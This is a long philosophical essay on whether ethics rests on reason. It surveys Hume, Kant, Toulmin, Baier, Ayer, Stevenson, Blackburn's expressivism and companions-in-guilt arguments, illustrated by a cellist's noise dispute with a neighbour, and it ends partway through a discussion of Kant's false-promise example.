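# Is Ethics a Form of Rational Reasoning?

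## What it means to call ethics rational or irrational

Ethics is the practice of judging what people ought to do and what is worth doing, and philosophers have disagreed since Plato about how much it depends on reason. In the eighteenth century, David Hume traced moral judgement to feeling. A generation later, Immanuel Kant held that wrongdoing goes against reason. Two centuries after Kant, the American philosopher Bernard Gert made the weaker claim that acting rightly never goes against reason. More recently, Blay Whitby has examined machines as moral advisors. These writers do not all answer the same question, and a quarrel between two neighbours can show how the questions differ.

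A cellist with an audition in six weeks works in an office all day and can practise only between nine and eleven at night. The man on the other side of the wall gets up at four to drive the first bus. Every further hour of practice is good for her and bad for him, so they have a conflict of interest in the ordinary sense that what is better for one party is worse for another. Lawyers and auditors use the phrase differently, for a private stake that compromises a professional duty. A person's "interest" can mean either what she wants or what makes her life go better. The two usually coincide, but the cellist may want to play until eleven when a night's rest would be better for her wrists.

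Reasoning could settle much of the quarrel, such as whether the sound carries into his bedroom or only into his kitchen, whether a practice mute would bring it below the level that wakes him, and whether her office has a room she could use at seven in the morning. It can also reveal inconsistencies. If she would complain about his drilling at five, she owes him an explanation of why her own noise is different. But even after they have worked through all this, an hour of her playing may still deprive him of an hour of sleep. Philosophers disagree about what reasoning can do at that point, and about whether she would be irrational to ignore the result.

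### Reasoning and its kinds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) defines reasoning as explicit thinking in which a person, guided responsibly by her assessment of the reasons, tries to reach a well-supported answer to a definite question. This definition leaves room for feeling and for more than one correct route to an answer, since the norms of good thinking rule out only some routes. Hume used "reason" far more narrowly, so he could deny that reason yields moral judgements without denying that people can think responsibly about what they ought to do.

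Theoretical reason deals with what to believe and practical reason with what to do. *Practical Reason* (Wallace and Kiesewetter 2024) describes both as capacities for settling a question by reflecting on reasons. Reasons for belief are typically evidence that something is true, while reasons for action are considerations that make an action worth doing. Whether a cello mute works is a theoretical question, and whether to fit it is a practical one. Someone can conclude that she ought to put the cello away but still go on playing, a failure philosophers call *akrasia*, or weakness of will.

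The least disputed norm of practical reason is instrumental rationality: taking effective means to one's ends, whatever the ends are. A cellist violates this norm if she wants the orchestra job and knows she must practise to get it, but never does. Many writers, some appealing to Hume, have thought that practical reason contains no other norms. On that view, practical reason can require her to respect the driver's sleep only if this serves something she already wants, such as peace on the stairs. Wallace and Kiesewetter point out that the instrumental norm itself applies to people whether or not they care to follow it, so anyone who rejects moral norms on the ground that no norm could bind in that way has to explain why the instrumental norm is an exception. This removes the quickest argument against moral norms, though it does not show that they have the same standing.

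### Five claims

"Ethics is rational" can mean any of five things.

The *answerability* claim is that moral judgements are answerable to reasons, meaning that argument and evidence can support them, count against them and correct them. If the driver accuses the cellist of wronging him and then learns that the lift motor, not the cellist, wakes him, he has a reason to withdraw the accusation and makes a mistake if he does not.

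According to the *method* claim, people can settle conflicts of interest systematically by stating the considerations they rely on and applying them in the same way to similar cases. They can do this even if no mechanical rule exists. The tenants might agree that whoever has the fewest alternatives gets the first choice of hours, and then hold the drummer on the third floor to the same terms.

Two further claims concern the agent. The *permission* claim is that acting morally is rationally permitted, so the cellist makes no error of reasoning if she stops at half past nine for the driver's sake and plays a worse audition as a result. The much stronger *requirement* claim is that acting morally is rationally required, so if she ought to stop and keeps playing, she is irrational as well as inconsiderate.

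The last claim is the *psychological* one, that reasoning in fact produces people's moral judgements. The driver may have reasoned his way to the judgement that his neighbour is selfish, or he may have formed it as soon as he felt irritated and found reasons for it later.

A person can hold some of these and reject others without contradiction, as with answerability and method. In occupied Paris, a student asked Jean-Paul Sartre whether to stay with his mother, who would otherwise be alone, or leave to join the Free French. Sartre used the case to argue that reasoning could not decide such a question. A less sceptical reader may think that some answers to the student are better than others, and that an argument for leaving can be a bad one, but doubt that any scheme stated in advance would settle his case and others like it. That reader accepts answerability and rejects method, at least for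 the hardest cases. The opposite combination is also possible. A tenants' committee can apply its noise rule consistently while its members believe that choosing that rule over another was a matter of taste.

It is even more common for an act to be rationally permissible without being rationally required, and the philosopher Kai Nielsen (1999) based his argument in *Moral Point of View Theories* on this distinction. In his view, philosophers have shown that people can be morally good without any failure of reason, but not that a free rider, who enjoys the benefits of other people's restraint and quietly exercises none, must be reasoning badly. The claim that moral goodness is rationally permissible is still worth making, because it can be disputed. Wallace and Kiesewetter describe a form of scepticism on which practical reason primarily concerns the agent's own good. If that is right, the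 cellist who sacrifices her audition may well be making a mistake.

Findings in psychology may cast doubt on whether people reach moral judgements by reasoning, but they do not by themselves show that those judgements cannot be right or wrong. Experimenters have found that people often cannot defend their moral intuitions, and that the order in which cases are presented changes the verdicts, even among professional philosophers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry reports these results and adds that they have not yet led anyone to revise the norms of moral reasoning, though they may. Similarly, a schoolboy who guesses the answer to a sum has not reasoned, but his answer is still right or wrong, and his teacher can show him which. Extending the doubt to whether moral judgements can be right or wrong would require a further argument that ethics has no comparable answers to get right.

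Someone who says that ethics is "not irrational" usually means either that moral claims can be supported or criticized with reasons, or that acting morally is rationally permitted. The first tends to be a reply to the accusation that moral talk is mere outburst, which can't be argued with, and the second to the accusation that people who put others first are fools. Neither reply shows that acting morally is rationally required. Much confusion comes from treating "not irrational" and "rationally required" as differing only in degree, when the cellist might not be irrational whether she stays up or stops, in which case neither choice is required.

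### Moral rationalism

Moral rationalism is a family of views that tie morality to reason. In *Rationalism in Ethics*, Birondo distinguishes an epistemological, a motivational and a metaethical thesis. Early modern rationalists tended to defend all three together, and Birondo thinks it is unsettled how they are logically related. None of the three exactly matches any of the five claims.

The essay collection *The many moral rationalisms* (2018) states the epistemological thesis as the claim that moral requirements are knowable *a priori*, that is, without relying on experience. This is a stronger claim than answerability. A person may think that evidence corrects moral judgements precisely because she thinks moral knowledge comes from experience of how people's arrangements turn out.

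The motivational thesis concerns how moral judgement moves people to act. Klocksiem (2020), in *Moral Rationalism and Moral Motivation*, sets out a common argument for a close link between moral judgement and motivation. It holds that moral facts are facts about what reasons we have, and that morality could hardly guide action if it could not move us, so moral judgements must motivate by their nature. He rejects the conclusion and denies any necessary connection between moral facts and motivation. The two sides disagree about people like the cellist, who sincerely agrees that she ought to stop but feels no pull to do so. She is not evidence against answerability, because her judgement may still be well supported. The psychological claim is related to the motivational thesis, but it concerns what goes into a moral judgement rather than its effects.

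Metaethical rationalism, the version most contemporary writers have in mind, is about the reasons that obligations give us. In *Three Kinds of Moral Rationalism*, Smith takes its core claim to be that moral facts entail facts about moral reasons for action. Birondo distinguishes a weak version from a strong one. On the weak version, a person with a moral obligation has some reason to fulfil it, but a reason of prudence might outweigh that reason. On the strong version, she has most reason to fulfil it, all things considered.

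Even the strong version does not establish the requirement claim, because a person can act against the strongest reasons without being irrational. Wallace and Kiesewetter borrow an example from Judith Thomson in which you flip the switch on entering a dark office and, through coincidences nobody could have foreseen, send a dangerous flash through the house next door. The facts gave you a compelling reason not to touch the switch, but flipping it was rational on the evidence you had. The same is true of a cellist who has no idea that anyone lives behind the wall. We can move from "she had most reason to stop" to "she was irrational not to" only by adding that the reasons were accessible to her and that a rational person responds to accessible reasons. The weak version does not even show that an act is permissible, since an act supported by some reason may have much stronger reasons against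 it. No form of moral rationalism on these lists amounts to the method claim, which is one reason to keep that claim separate.

Philosophical argument is relevant to claims about answerability, permission and requirement. Formal derivations are relevant to claims about method because they show what each systematic procedure assumes and what conclusions it produces. Experiments, clinical cases and field studies are relevant to the psychological claim. Tests of machines show whether a system gives acceptable moral answers, but not whether it gives them because of the considerations that make them right.

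### Morality as a way of harmonising interests

The method claim fits naturally into a tradition that starts from the purpose of morality. Stephen Toulmin began this tradition with *The Place of Reason in Ethics* in 1950. Philosophers of the day argued mostly about whether "good" names a property, reports a feeling or expresses a disguised command. Toulmin thought all three theories failed because none explained what makes one moral argument better than another. He held that standards of good reasoning depend on the purpose of the activity. The purpose of science is reliable prediction, so a good scientific reason is one that helps to predict. In a passage quoted by the book's critic Donald Williams, Toulmin says the purpose of ethics is to "make the fulfillment of everyone's aims and desires as far as possible compatible."

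Toulmin derived two kinds of moral reason from this purpose, according to the summary of his book in *An Examination of the Place of Reason in Ethics* (McGreal and Roth, 2022). One relates an act to the community's moral code, and the other relates it to the suffering or inconvenience it would spare people. The two operate at different levels. If the building bans instruments after ten, the cellist who plays at half past nine need only cite the rule, and her neighbour may not reopen the question every evening by weighing that evening's inconvenience. He may ask whether the rule itself is a good one, which depends on the suffering or inconvenience to everyone in the building. In Toulmin's own example, a driver on a winding mountain road does the right thing by keeping to the left, as British law requires, even though the result is a collision with a car on the wrong side.

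When two moral rules conflict, people have to estimate the consequences and choose the lesser evil. When two courses of action satisfy every moral test equally well, moral reasoning can't decide between them, and people choose on other grounds. McGreal and Roth call the whole procedure inductive because it relies on evidence of how practices have worked out. Nielsen reads Toulmin as treating moral reasoning as a mode distinct from both induction and deduction. The two readings are compatible if the evidence about practices is inductive and the standard for judging them is moral.

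Toulmin also set a limit to the procedure. Asked whether it is better to have one wife or up to four, he replied that the institutions belong to different ways of life, which can be compared only as wholes, and that the final decision is personal. Williams, who writes as a Christian believer in objective values, objects that this leaves outsiders with no moral ground for condemning a community that decides to exterminate some of its own members. Bertrand Russell had similarly complained that the theory would not have convinced Hitler, and Toulmin answered that nobody prescribes logic as a treatment for lunatics. Williams is right that this reply misses the point, which was whether the outsiders would be justified, regardless of whom they convinced. Toulmin could have given a better answer, that killing people does not make their aims compatible with anyone else's. But that answer works only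 if the victims are among the "everyone" whose aims count, and the purpose of harmonising interests does not by itself determine who is included.

Kurt Baier's *The Moral Point of View* (1958) addresses whose interests count. For Baier, to take the moral point of view is to regard the group's rules as regulating people who are all equally important centres of desires, needs and aspirations. Moral rules are for the good of everyone alike. A moral conviction is justified if everyone who honestly took this point of view, thought clearly and logically, and knew the relevant facts would agree to it. This rules out the exterminators, but, as Nielsen describes, critics such as J. L. Mackie and D. H. Monro objected that Baier had described modern liberal morality and called it morality as such. His definition implies that a caste society has no morality at all, rather than a bad one. Nielsen suggests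 that a defender could accept the restriction and claim only to set out what people in liberal societies are committed to, and why. A procedure for settling conflicts thus still needs a decision about whose interests count and how much, which cannot be derived from the aim of keeping the peace.

Baier also wanted the function of morality to show why people should be moral. He argued that everyone is better off if all accept rules that override self-interest. Nielsen thinks this convincingly explains why *we* should have a morality, but not why *I* should obey it. For example, every tenant in a building does better with quiet hours, but a cellist who lives there does best if everyone else observes them and she can safely ignore them. Thornton (1964), in *Can the Moral Point of View Be Justified?*, went further and argued that whether it is rational to choose duty over self-interest depends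 on whether the agent already accepts the moral point of view.

Another objection is that the tradition makes morality too narrow. P. F. Strawson (1961), in *Social Morality and Individual Ideal*, observed that people live by ideals of life, such as personal honour, contemplation or selfless service, and that these ideals govern their most important choices. If the cellist lived alone on a farm and let her gift go to waste, some would say that she had failed in a duty to herself, even though she had no neighbours whose interests needed harmonising with hers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* reports Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's related argument that harm to others cannot be what unites moral judgements, because moral ideals exist and many people condemn some acts that harm nobody.

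Part of the disagreement is over the word "moral". Bloomfield (2019), in *Moral Point of View*, contrasts two uses of it. In one, a person's morality is her rule of life, whatever principles she treats as having final authority. In the other, morality is typically a social check on self-interest. The choice affects the requirement claim in particular. If morality is simply the rule a person treats as final, then flouting it is weakness of will, and calling that irrational is hardly controversial. But a ruthless free rider can also have a rule of life and follow it, so he is not irrational in this way. The requirement claim is bold only when "morality" includes a regard for other people that the agent may not share.

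Strawson himself gave the best reply in defense of the narrow conception. People can live by most ideals only in some form of society, and no society exists unless its members regularly meet certain expectations. Morality in a minimal sense is the set of rules that secures this. He granted that the ordinary notion includes more, since being moral also matters in itself, but he defended the minimal sense as a useful tool of analysis. A defender of Toulmin and Baier can add that their account already includes ideals among the aspirations that the rules have to accommodate. Duties to oneself are harder to fit in. One might treat the cellist at fifty as a second party with an interest in what she does with her talent at twenty-five, but this turns a duty to oneself into prudence, which most writers distinguish from morality.

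The reply succeeds if the tradition claims only that harmonising interests is one of morality's tasks. It fails if the tradition claims that this is morality's only task, because treating an ideal as one more desire leaves out its holder's belief that it is a better way to live. Strawson thought it futile to combine such ideals into a single coherent system, and he did not want their variety reduced. He also noted that people with different ideals get in each other's way because their lives interact. The method claim applies to these conflicts. The cellist and the driver can use the method to divide the evening without deciding whether a life given to music is better than a life of early shifts.

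## Whether moral claims can be supported by argument

Any method of dividing the evening between the cellist and the driver starts from moral judgements, for example that his sleep matters, or that she may not claim an exemption she would refuse to others. If argument cannot support these judgements, a systematic method only organises people's likes and dislikes. Most philosophers who doubt that argument can support moral judgements have drawn on Hume, or on the twentieth-century writers who turned his doubts into a theory of moral language.

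### Hume's argument from motivation

Hume, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), attacked rationalists who thought that people recognise right and wrong by comparing ideas, much as they recognise truths of geometry, and that the results bind every rational being, God included. His main argument is short:

1. Moral judgements move people to act, or to hold back.
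2. Reason alone never moves anyone to act.
3. So moral judgements do not come from reason alone.

He supports the first premise by appealing to common experience. People do some things because they think them duties and refrain from others because they think them unjust. If morality had no such influence, nobody would bother to teach it.

Hume had defended the second premise earlier in the *Treatise*, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, where he divides reasoning into two kinds. Demonstration traces relations between ideas, as in arithmetic. A merchant adds up an account, but only because he wants to know what he must pay. Probable reasoning traces causes and effects. The cellist can use it to learn that a mute will quieten her instrument, but she will reach for the mute only if she cares about the noise or something the noise will bring. In both cases reasoning directs an impulse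 that comes from elsewhere. Hume adds that only things which represent the world, such as beliefs, can be true or false. Passions represent nothing, so reason cannot contradict them. Being angry is in this respect like being thirsty or more than five feet tall. These arguments support his remark that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions."

The conclusion follows if the premises are true and "move" means the same in both, but opponents have attacked each premise. Suppose that moral judgements move only people who already want to do right. Then the belief that she ought to stop, like the belief about the mute, would move her only when joined to a desire, and reason might well discover that belief. Hume's argument therefore needs moral judgements to move people without a separate desire. It is hard to be sure that they do, because some people sincerely agree that they ought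 to stop and feel no pull to do so.

Followers of Kant reject the second premise. They hold that recognising a reason to do something can itself produce the motive to do it. Hume's merchant example does not refute this view, because it shows only that knowledge of causes moves nobody who has no end in view. It does not show that reason cannot discover which ends are worth having. Hume excludes that possibility by definition, since for him reason discovers only relations between ideas and matters of fact. Much of the argument depends on this definition of reasoning, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral reasoning calls "exceedingly narrow".

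Hume did offer separate grounds for thinking that wrongness is neither a relation nor a matter of fact. His example against relations is an oak whose seed grows into a sapling that overtops and kills the parent tree. The relations are the same as when a child murders his parent, yet nobody condemns the sapling. If someone objects that the sapling has no will, Hume answers that the will only causes the killing and leaves the relations unchanged. This answer is weak, because killing someone while knowing that he is your father is surely a relation to him too, and the sapling has no such relation to the oak. Hume's argument about matters of fact is harder to answer. He suggests that if you examine a wilful murder from every side, you will find motives, intentions and thoughts, but no further fact that is its viciousness, until you look into yourself and find a feeling of disapproval.

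Hume observed that writers on morality move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. He was right that the step needs explaining, but the problem may be less specific to ethics than it looks. The philosopher Charles Pigden has compared it to the fact that premises which never mention hedgehogs yield no interesting conclusions about hedgehogs. A moral conclusion needs a moral premise, and it remains open whether anything can support that premise.

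Hume still thought that some moral reactions are better than others. In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, he considers an objection to his theory that moral approval comes from sympathy. Sympathy weakens with distance, but people approve of the same qualities in China as in England. Hume answers that people's positions differ and keep changing, so they could not talk to one another on reasonable terms if each judged only from his own position. They therefore settle on "steady and general points of view" and correct their reactions accordingly. A diligent servant may arouse warmer feelings than Marcus Brutus does in a history book, but nobody calls the servant more admirable for that reason, because we know how we would feel if we were equally close to Brutus. Similarly, we do not think a beautiful face is less beautiful when we see it from twenty paces. When people cannot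 correct their feelings, they at least correct what they say.

From this standpoint people also disregard their own interest. They do not blame a man for opposing them when his own interest is at stake. If the driver calls the cellist wicked for practising, he can ask himself whether he would say the same of a stranger who practised beside somebody else's bedroom, and he may have to take the word back. Hume noticed that people say reason requires this impartiality, but he thought they were mistaking a calm passion for reason because it causes so little disturbance. The name hardly matters for the answerability claim, since Hume has still described a way to discover that a moral judgement was mistaken and correct it. The standard he describes depends on human feeling, however, and creatures with quite different sympathies might take up the same standpoint and reach different verdicts.

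### What the emotivists thought argument could settle

Hume wrote that when you call an action vicious, you mean only that you have a feeling of blame when you contemplate it. Taken literally, this makes a moral judgement a report about the speaker, true if she has the feeling and false otherwise. Ayer, in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), rejected that view and replaced it with a more radical one. David Wiggins, in *Ayer's Ethical Theory* (1991), describes the book's chapter on ethics as clearly influenced by Hume though inconsistent with him.

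Ayer argued that "Stealing is wrong" states nothing. He assumed that a statement that is not true by definition has meaning only if experience could count for or against it. He argued that "Stealing is wrong" cannot mean that most people disapprove of stealing, that the speaker does, or that stealing reduces happiness, because a person can deny any of these equivalences without contradicting himself. Nor can it report a special moral fact known by intuition, since intuitions conflict and nobody has a test to decide between them. On Ayer's view, to tell someone "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" is to state that he stole it, in a tone of horror. The tone expresses disapproval without asserting that the speaker disapproves, just as a person's voice can express boredom while he talks about something else. Ayer thought people also use moral words to prompt action. "Duty" has the effect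 of a command, "ought" of a milder one, and "good" of little more than a suggestion.

The elimination depends on its first assumption, and critics soon asked what experience could count for or against that assumption. Ayer later treated it as a definition, which other philosophers are free to reject. However, his account of how people use moral words does not depend on the assumption and deserves separate consideration.

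Ayer's view that moral judgments express feelings faced an obvious objection, which he took from the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore. If one man calls thrift a virtue and another calls it a vice, they seem to contradict each other, but two expressions of feeling cannot do that. Ayer accepted this and denied that people ever really dispute about values. When we try to change someone's moral opinion, he argued, we try to show that he has misjudged the agent's motive, the effects of the act, or the circumstances. We may also appeal to consistency. If he condemns every act of a certain type, and we show that this act is of that type, he must condemn it too. Such arguments usually succeed because the parties have had a similar moral education. When an opponent accepts all the facts, applies his principles consistently and still disagrees, Ayer thought that no further argument is possible and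 that people then turn to abuse. He challenged doubters to invent an argument about value that does not reduce to a question of logic or of fact.

The way people use comparisons may answer that challenge. Someone asks the driver whether he would be as angry if the noise came from a crying baby. He says no, because a baby cannot help it. The other person replies that the cellist, given her working hours, can hardly help it either. They agree about the facts, and he has not contradicted himself. They are arguing about whether one difference between the two cases matters, and neither logic nor observation decides that. Ayer could call this an appeal to consistency, but consistency would then include a judgement about which cases are relevantly alike, and that judgement is partly moral.

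Charles Stevenson, an American philosopher who developed emotivism at book length in *Ethics and Language* (1944), gave Moore a better reply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* sets out his distinction between disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude. Two people who want to dine together disagree in attitude if one wants a restaurant with music and the other wants somewhere quiet. Neither need believe anything false, but they cannot both have what they want. A union and a company arguing over wages typically disagree in both ways, with different beliefs about the cost of living and the company's profits, and opposed attitudes to a pay rise. Agreement on every fact would not settle the moral issue if their aims still diverged, but agreement in attitude would settle it, even if they still disputed some of the facts.

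On Stevenson's account, people do disagree about values, but it is still in question whether a clash of attitudes counts as disagreement. Bex-Priestley and Shemmer, in *A Normative Theory of Disagreement*, begin with a puzzle: if moral judgements are more like desires than beliefs, it is unclear why we should think people disagree in them so often. Stevenson tended to describe a disagreement as involving at least one party who wants to change the other's attitude. Yet a Roman slave-owner and a modern opponent of slavery seem to disagree, although they can never meet. The most charitable reading is that Stevenson was describing the activity of having a disagreement and took the underlying conflict of attitudes for granted.

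Stevenson's account of reasons caused more trouble. He counted as a reason any factual statement that a speaker thinks likely to alter attitudes, and some critics accused him of replacing moral reasoning with propaganda. An encyclopedia entry, *Stevenson, Charles L. (1908–1979)*, replies that he claimed only that rational methods have limits and that persuasion plays a part even where people use them. He also insisted that parties to an argument might be open to changing their own minds. That clears him of recommending propaganda. But suppose one neighbour tells the tenants' meeting that the driver starts work at four, and another says that the cellist is a foreigner. Both statements may be true and may shift attitudes. Stevenson granted that a reason in his sense need not be valid, but his definition gives no way to tell which ones are.

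Michael Smith (2025), in *The Ethics of Agency*, recounts how these limits on argument came to look worse at the end of the Second World War, when emotivism began to seem incredible. He separates fundamental moral judgements, which on the emotivist view express what people want for its own sake, from judgements that also depend on beliefs about the world. Someone who favours democracy because it reduces suffering can lose an argument about whether it does. But if two people disagree about whether suffering matters at all, the emotivist has no argument to offer, only non-rational persuasion. After the Nazi atrocities, many philosophers could not accept that the Allies and the Nazis differed only in what they wanted. Yale refused Stevenson tenure in these years, apparently because he had concluded that reason might be unable to resolve some moral disputes. However, an unwelcome conclusion may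 still be true, and an emotivist can oppose Nazism as strongly as anyone. R. M. Hare, who served in the war, still held that moral claims are neither true nor false, but he tried to find a larger role for argument within that view.

### The Frege–Geach problem

A more damaging objection comes from logic. The British philosopher Peter Geach developed it in the 1960s from an observation of Gottlob Frege's, that a sentence can keep the same content whether or not anyone asserts it. Consider this argument:

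1. Lying is wrong.
2. If lying is wrong, getting your brother to lie is wrong.
3. So getting your brother to lie is wrong.

The conclusion clearly follows. Ayer can explain the first line as an expression of the speaker's disapproval of lying. But she does not express disapproval of lying in the second line, where the same words come after "if". A man who thinks lying is harmless can accept the second line, since accepting it commits him only to what would hold if lying were wrong. If the meaning of "wrong" consists in the disapproval it expresses, the word changes its meaning between the lines, and the argument is no better than this one: there is a bat in the attic, namely a cricket bat; if there is a bat in the attic, there is a mammal in the attic; so there is a mammal in the attic.

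Those who think moral sentences are true or false can easily explain this. "Lying is wrong" has the same content in both lines, so the conclusion must be true if both premises are. Smith notes that derivations of this kind seem to require contents that are true or false, and emotivists deny that moral judgements have such contents. The same difficulty arises outside "if" sentences, because people also ask whether lying is wrong, wonder about it, and say that either lying is wrong or their mothers misled them, all without disapproving of anything.

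Stevenson knew that a sentence like "This legislation is just" need not express approval when it is part of "Vote for this legislation only if it is just". He identified a word's meaning with a standing disposition to express and arouse attitudes, and compared this to coffee's power to stimulate, which remains the same even when a cup fails to wake someone. That may allow "wrong" to keep one meaning throughout the argument, but it does not explain why someone who accepts both premises and denies the conclusion has made a mistake.

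Simon Blackburn tried to explain it in *Spreading the Word* (1984). Blackburn is an expressivist, the current term for successors of the emotivists, and he named his programme quasi-realism. He assumes that moral judgements express attitudes, then tries to show why people with such attitudes would come to speak of moral truth and why they are entitled to continue. For conditionals, he proposed that people have attitudes towards combinations of attitudes as well as towards acts. The three lines then work as follows.

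On Blackburn's proposal, a person who accepts "Lying is wrong" disapproves of lying. If she also accepts "If lying is wrong, getting your brother to lie is wrong", she disapproves of a combination of attitudes: disapproving of lying but not of getting a brother to lie. If she then refuses to accept that getting her brother to lie is wrong, she has the combination she disapproves of. Blackburn described such a person as having a fractured sensibility. The proposal also explains how someone who thinks lying harmless can accept the conditional, because he can disapprove of the combination without having either part of it.

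The main difficulty is that having attitudes one disapproves of seems to be the wrong kind of mistake. A woman who envies her sister and despises herself for it is unhappy, and perhaps at fault, but she has not contradicted herself. Someone who asserts the two premises and denies the conclusion has contradicted himself. Mark van Roojen developed this objection in the 1990s by comparing the conditional with an openly moral sentence about attitudes: "It is wrong to disapprove of lying without disapproving of getting your brother to lie." On Blackburn's account this sentence expresses the same attitude as the conditional, so it should support the same inference, but it does not. If a sect were going to burn down a village because anyone in it condemned lying but not getting a brother to lie, a villager might think it very wrong to risk having that combination of attitudes. He could still condemn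 lying and, without contradiction, deny that getting a brother to lie is wrong.

Blackburn later revised the account so that accepting "if lying is wrong, getting your brother to lie is wrong" means committing oneself either to give up the first claim or to accept the second. Someone who accepts the premises and rejects the conclusion then has commitments that she cannot carry out together, which sounds more like inconsistency. But Blackburn now has to explain when two attitudes are inconsistent, and Nicholas Unwin showed that even the word "not" raises this problem. A person who thinks that lying is *not* wrong tolerates lying. This is more than lacking disapproval of lying, since a baby lacks it too, and it is different from disapproving of telling the truth. The account therefore has to explain why disapproving of lying is inconsistent with tolerating it. Two beliefs are inconsistent when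 the things believed cannot both be true. Disapproval and tolerance are two attitudes to a single thing, so that explanation is unavailable, and simply declaring them inconsistent assumes what the theory set out to explain. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology*, Allan Gibbard treats moral judgement as the acceptance of norms that forbid, permit or require actions. His version of expressivism has a similar problem, because he must explain why accepting a norm that forbids lying excludes accepting one that permits it.

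Expressivists are still working on these questions, and an unsolved problem does not refute expressivism. But the fact that they see a problem here matters for the answerability claim. Blackburn accepts that the inference about the brother is valid and tests his theory by whether it can explain why, rather than telling people to stop drawing moral conclusions from moral premises.

### Companions in guilt

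Ayer objected that moral judgements fail a standard that judgements of fact can meet. Defenders of the companions-in-guilt argument question whether anything that guides judgements of fact could meet the same standard. J. L. Mackie, who believed that moral claims aim at truth but are all false, named this style of argument in 1977. Terence Cuneo defended a version of it at length in *The Normative Web* (2007).

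Suppose a lift engineer proves to the driver that the motor wakes him, but he goes on blaming the cello because he would rather be angry with a person. He ought to change his mind whatever he wants, even if he has no wish to know the truth. No instrument detects this "ought", and people sometimes dispute what the evidence requires them to believe. Moral "oughts" make philosophers suspicious because they have these same features. If the features discredit the claim that the cellist ought to stop at half past nine, they equally discredit the claim that the driver ought to believe the engineer. But a sceptic can hardly give up the second kind of claim, because he has offered arguments against morality and presumably thinks that people who can find no fault in them ought to accept their conclusion. On this argument, then, the features discredit neither kind of claim. The argument extends to belief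 the point that Wallace and Kiesewetter make about taking the means to one's ends.

Christopher Cowie has developed a serious reply, which denies that the two cases are alike. The engineer's measurements make it very likely that the motor is to blame. This is a relation between evidence and a hypothesis, and a moral sceptic can accept it without adding that the driver ought to believe the hypothesis regardless of what he wants. If the driver wants the truth, he has an ordinary instrumental reason to follow the evidence. Jonas Olson goes further and accepts that nobody has reasons for belief that bind regardless of desire. He thinks arguing for this is not self-defeating, because an argument can be sound without anyone having a reason of that kind to believe its conclusion.

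The sceptic's position is consistent, but many people will find its implications harder to believe than the moral claims he began by doubting. Thomas Kelly has pointed out that someone who does not want to know how a film ends still acquires a reason to believe in a particular ending when a friend blurts it out. The sceptic must reply that she acquires only evidence, not a reason. He must also stop saying that the driver is making an error in ignoring the engineer, unless the driver cares about being right. Even so, the companions-in-guilt argument defeats only the objection that no "ought" could bind people regardless of their desires. Every particular moral judgement still needs support, and Hume's argument is unaffected because it concerns what moves people to act rather than what binds them.

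### Criticism that every side accepts

Hume allowed that people can call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when it leads someone to choose means that will not work. A man who longs for a fruit, for example, stops longing for it once you convince him that it tastes foul. Strictly, Hume placed the fault in the belief, not the passion. Ayer added inconsistency between a person's principles and his verdicts. Smith describes a similar list in Bernard Williams, a later philosopher in Hume's tradition. For Williams, we can criticize a person by showing that her beliefs are false or unjustified, or that what she wants as a means does not fit what she wants for its own sake and what she believes about how to get it.

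This covers more of an ordinary quarrel than it may seem to, because people are often wrong about which of their convictions are fundamental. For example, a tenant who insists that playing music at night is wrong in itself may lose interest when he learns that everyone within earshot is deaf. He then discovers that his conviction depended on believing that the music disturbed people.

Philosophers still disagree about the person whose view survives all such criticism. A driver might have every fact right, apply his principle to himself and still hold that nobody should ever make music. Ayer would have no argument left against him. Hume could invite him to judge from a more general point of view, but the driver would have a motive to accept only if he cared about reaching judgements he could share with other people. Philosophers who believe in moral truth would say he is mistaken, but they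 would then have to show him why.

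## Whether acting wrongly is irrational, and acting rightly is not

A person who has every fact right and applies his principles to himself might still contradict himself without noticing. If all wrongdoers did so, philosophers could correct them without sharing their feelings or aims, because the correction would depend only on the fact that wrongdoers act and think. Kant, Alan Gewirth and Christine Korsgaard each tried to derive moral requirements from rational agency alone. If any of them succeeded, the requirement claim is true, and people who act wrongly are irrational as well as bad.

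### Kant and the false promise

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant describes a man who needs to borrow money and knows he can never repay it, but also knows that nobody will lend to him unless he promises to repay. The man's *maxim*, the principle he acts on, is to borrow money when he needs it and promise to repay it, although he knows he never will. Kant imagines this maxim as a universal law, so that everyone who needs money makes such promises. Lenders would then laugh at the promises, and nobody could get money by making them. The man therefore cannot will that his maxim become a universal law and also intend to act on it, and Kant concludes that acting on it is wrong.

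Readers have disagreed about where the contradiction lies. Hegel objected, about a similar case, that a world without property contains no contradiction. Korsgaard has a good answer on Kant's behalf. She argues that the man's purpose contradicts the world he would have to will, because his way of getting money works only while most other people do not use it. On her reading, he makes something close to an instrumental error, since he wills an end together with a world in which his means to it would fail.

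But the man does not will that everybody borrow as he does. He wants other people to stay honest so that his lie will work. Kantians reply that reasons are general, so if his need for money justifies his lie, the same need would justify anyone's. He can accept that without wanting anyone else to lie. A chess player can agree that her opponent has an excellent reason to take her queen and still hope that he overlooks the move. Kantians need a further argument to show that the borrower must be willing for others to act on the same reasons he does.

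The better-known difficulty is that the test's result depends on how one describes the maxim. Suppose the man's maxim is to promise falsely whenever he needs exactly 340 thalers on the second Tuesday in March. Everyone could adopt it and promising would survive, because hardly anyone would be in that position. Harmless plans can also fail the test. The cellist may decide to practise in a room at her office at seven in the morning because nobody else uses it then, but if everyone did the same, the room would be full.

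Onora O'Neill and other Kantians reply that a maxim is the principle that guides the agent, not any description that fits what he does. The borrower would have lied on a Wednesday too, so the date is not part of his maxim. The cellist's underlying principle is to practise where she will disturb nobody, which everyone could adopt. This reply deals with details invented to pass the test, but it does not help with a man who sincerely limits himself to lenders who will forget his promise. Everyone could act on his principle and it would still work, even though it is nastier than the original borrower's.

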